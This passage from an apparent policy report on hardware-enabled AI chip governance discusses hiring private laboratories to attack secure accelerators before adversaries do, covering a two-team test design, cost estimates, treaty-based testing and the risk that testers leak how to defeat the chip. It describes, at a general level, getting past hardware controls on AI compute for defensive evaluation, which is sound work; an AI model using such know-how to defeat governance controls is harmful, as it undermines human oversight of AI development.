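Private laboratories are probably most useful to a large state for extra capacity and unusual skills. A small, wealthy state would depend on these laboratories much more, at least at first. It could follow the Emirati example and recruit foreigners to lead the work while its own engineers learned from them. Chip makers should therefore not assume that only a few major powers could mount an invasive attack.

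### Hiring the laboratories to test governed chips

A chip maker could hire the same people before an attacker did. The maker's consent removes most of the legal obstacles, and the maker can supply documents and test samples. It can also still change the silicon.

The maker could employ two teams. One would have the full design and look for the best attack, while the other would start with an ordinary chip and have to find the security module on its own. Comparing how long each team took would show how much the chip's security depended on keeping its design secret. If an open-source design such as flexHEG made that comparison less useful, the second team could concentrate on getting through the enclosure.

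A $2.3 million test would add less than 0.1% to the cost of 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, and the larger $13 million effort would add about 0.4%. Both are below the extra 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne think owners would normally tolerate for a secure enclosure, although the enclosure itself would use up part of that allowance.

Testing would be harder to organise for a treaty, because each side might distrust a laboratory that the other had chosen or could compel. The two sides could each appoint a laboratory, give both the same samples and agree in advance on what counts as a successful attack. Ansari describes a proposed framework for auditing AI in which destructive testing of hardware samples is part of the highest level of assurance. The framework's creators did not yet consider that level technically or organisationally feasible.

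Inspectors would also need to test chips from later production runs, because the chips a maker sends to a laboratory may differ from those it sells. A laboratory could compare random samples with the approved design, as the Bochum team did, to look for changes made at the factory.

The testers would finish the job knowing more about how to defeat the chip than almost anyone else. Secrecy agreements would help, but they would not stop a hostile state from offering the testers a large salary. The maker could limit the danger by keeping production keys away from the laboratory and blocking every practical attack before the chip went on sale.
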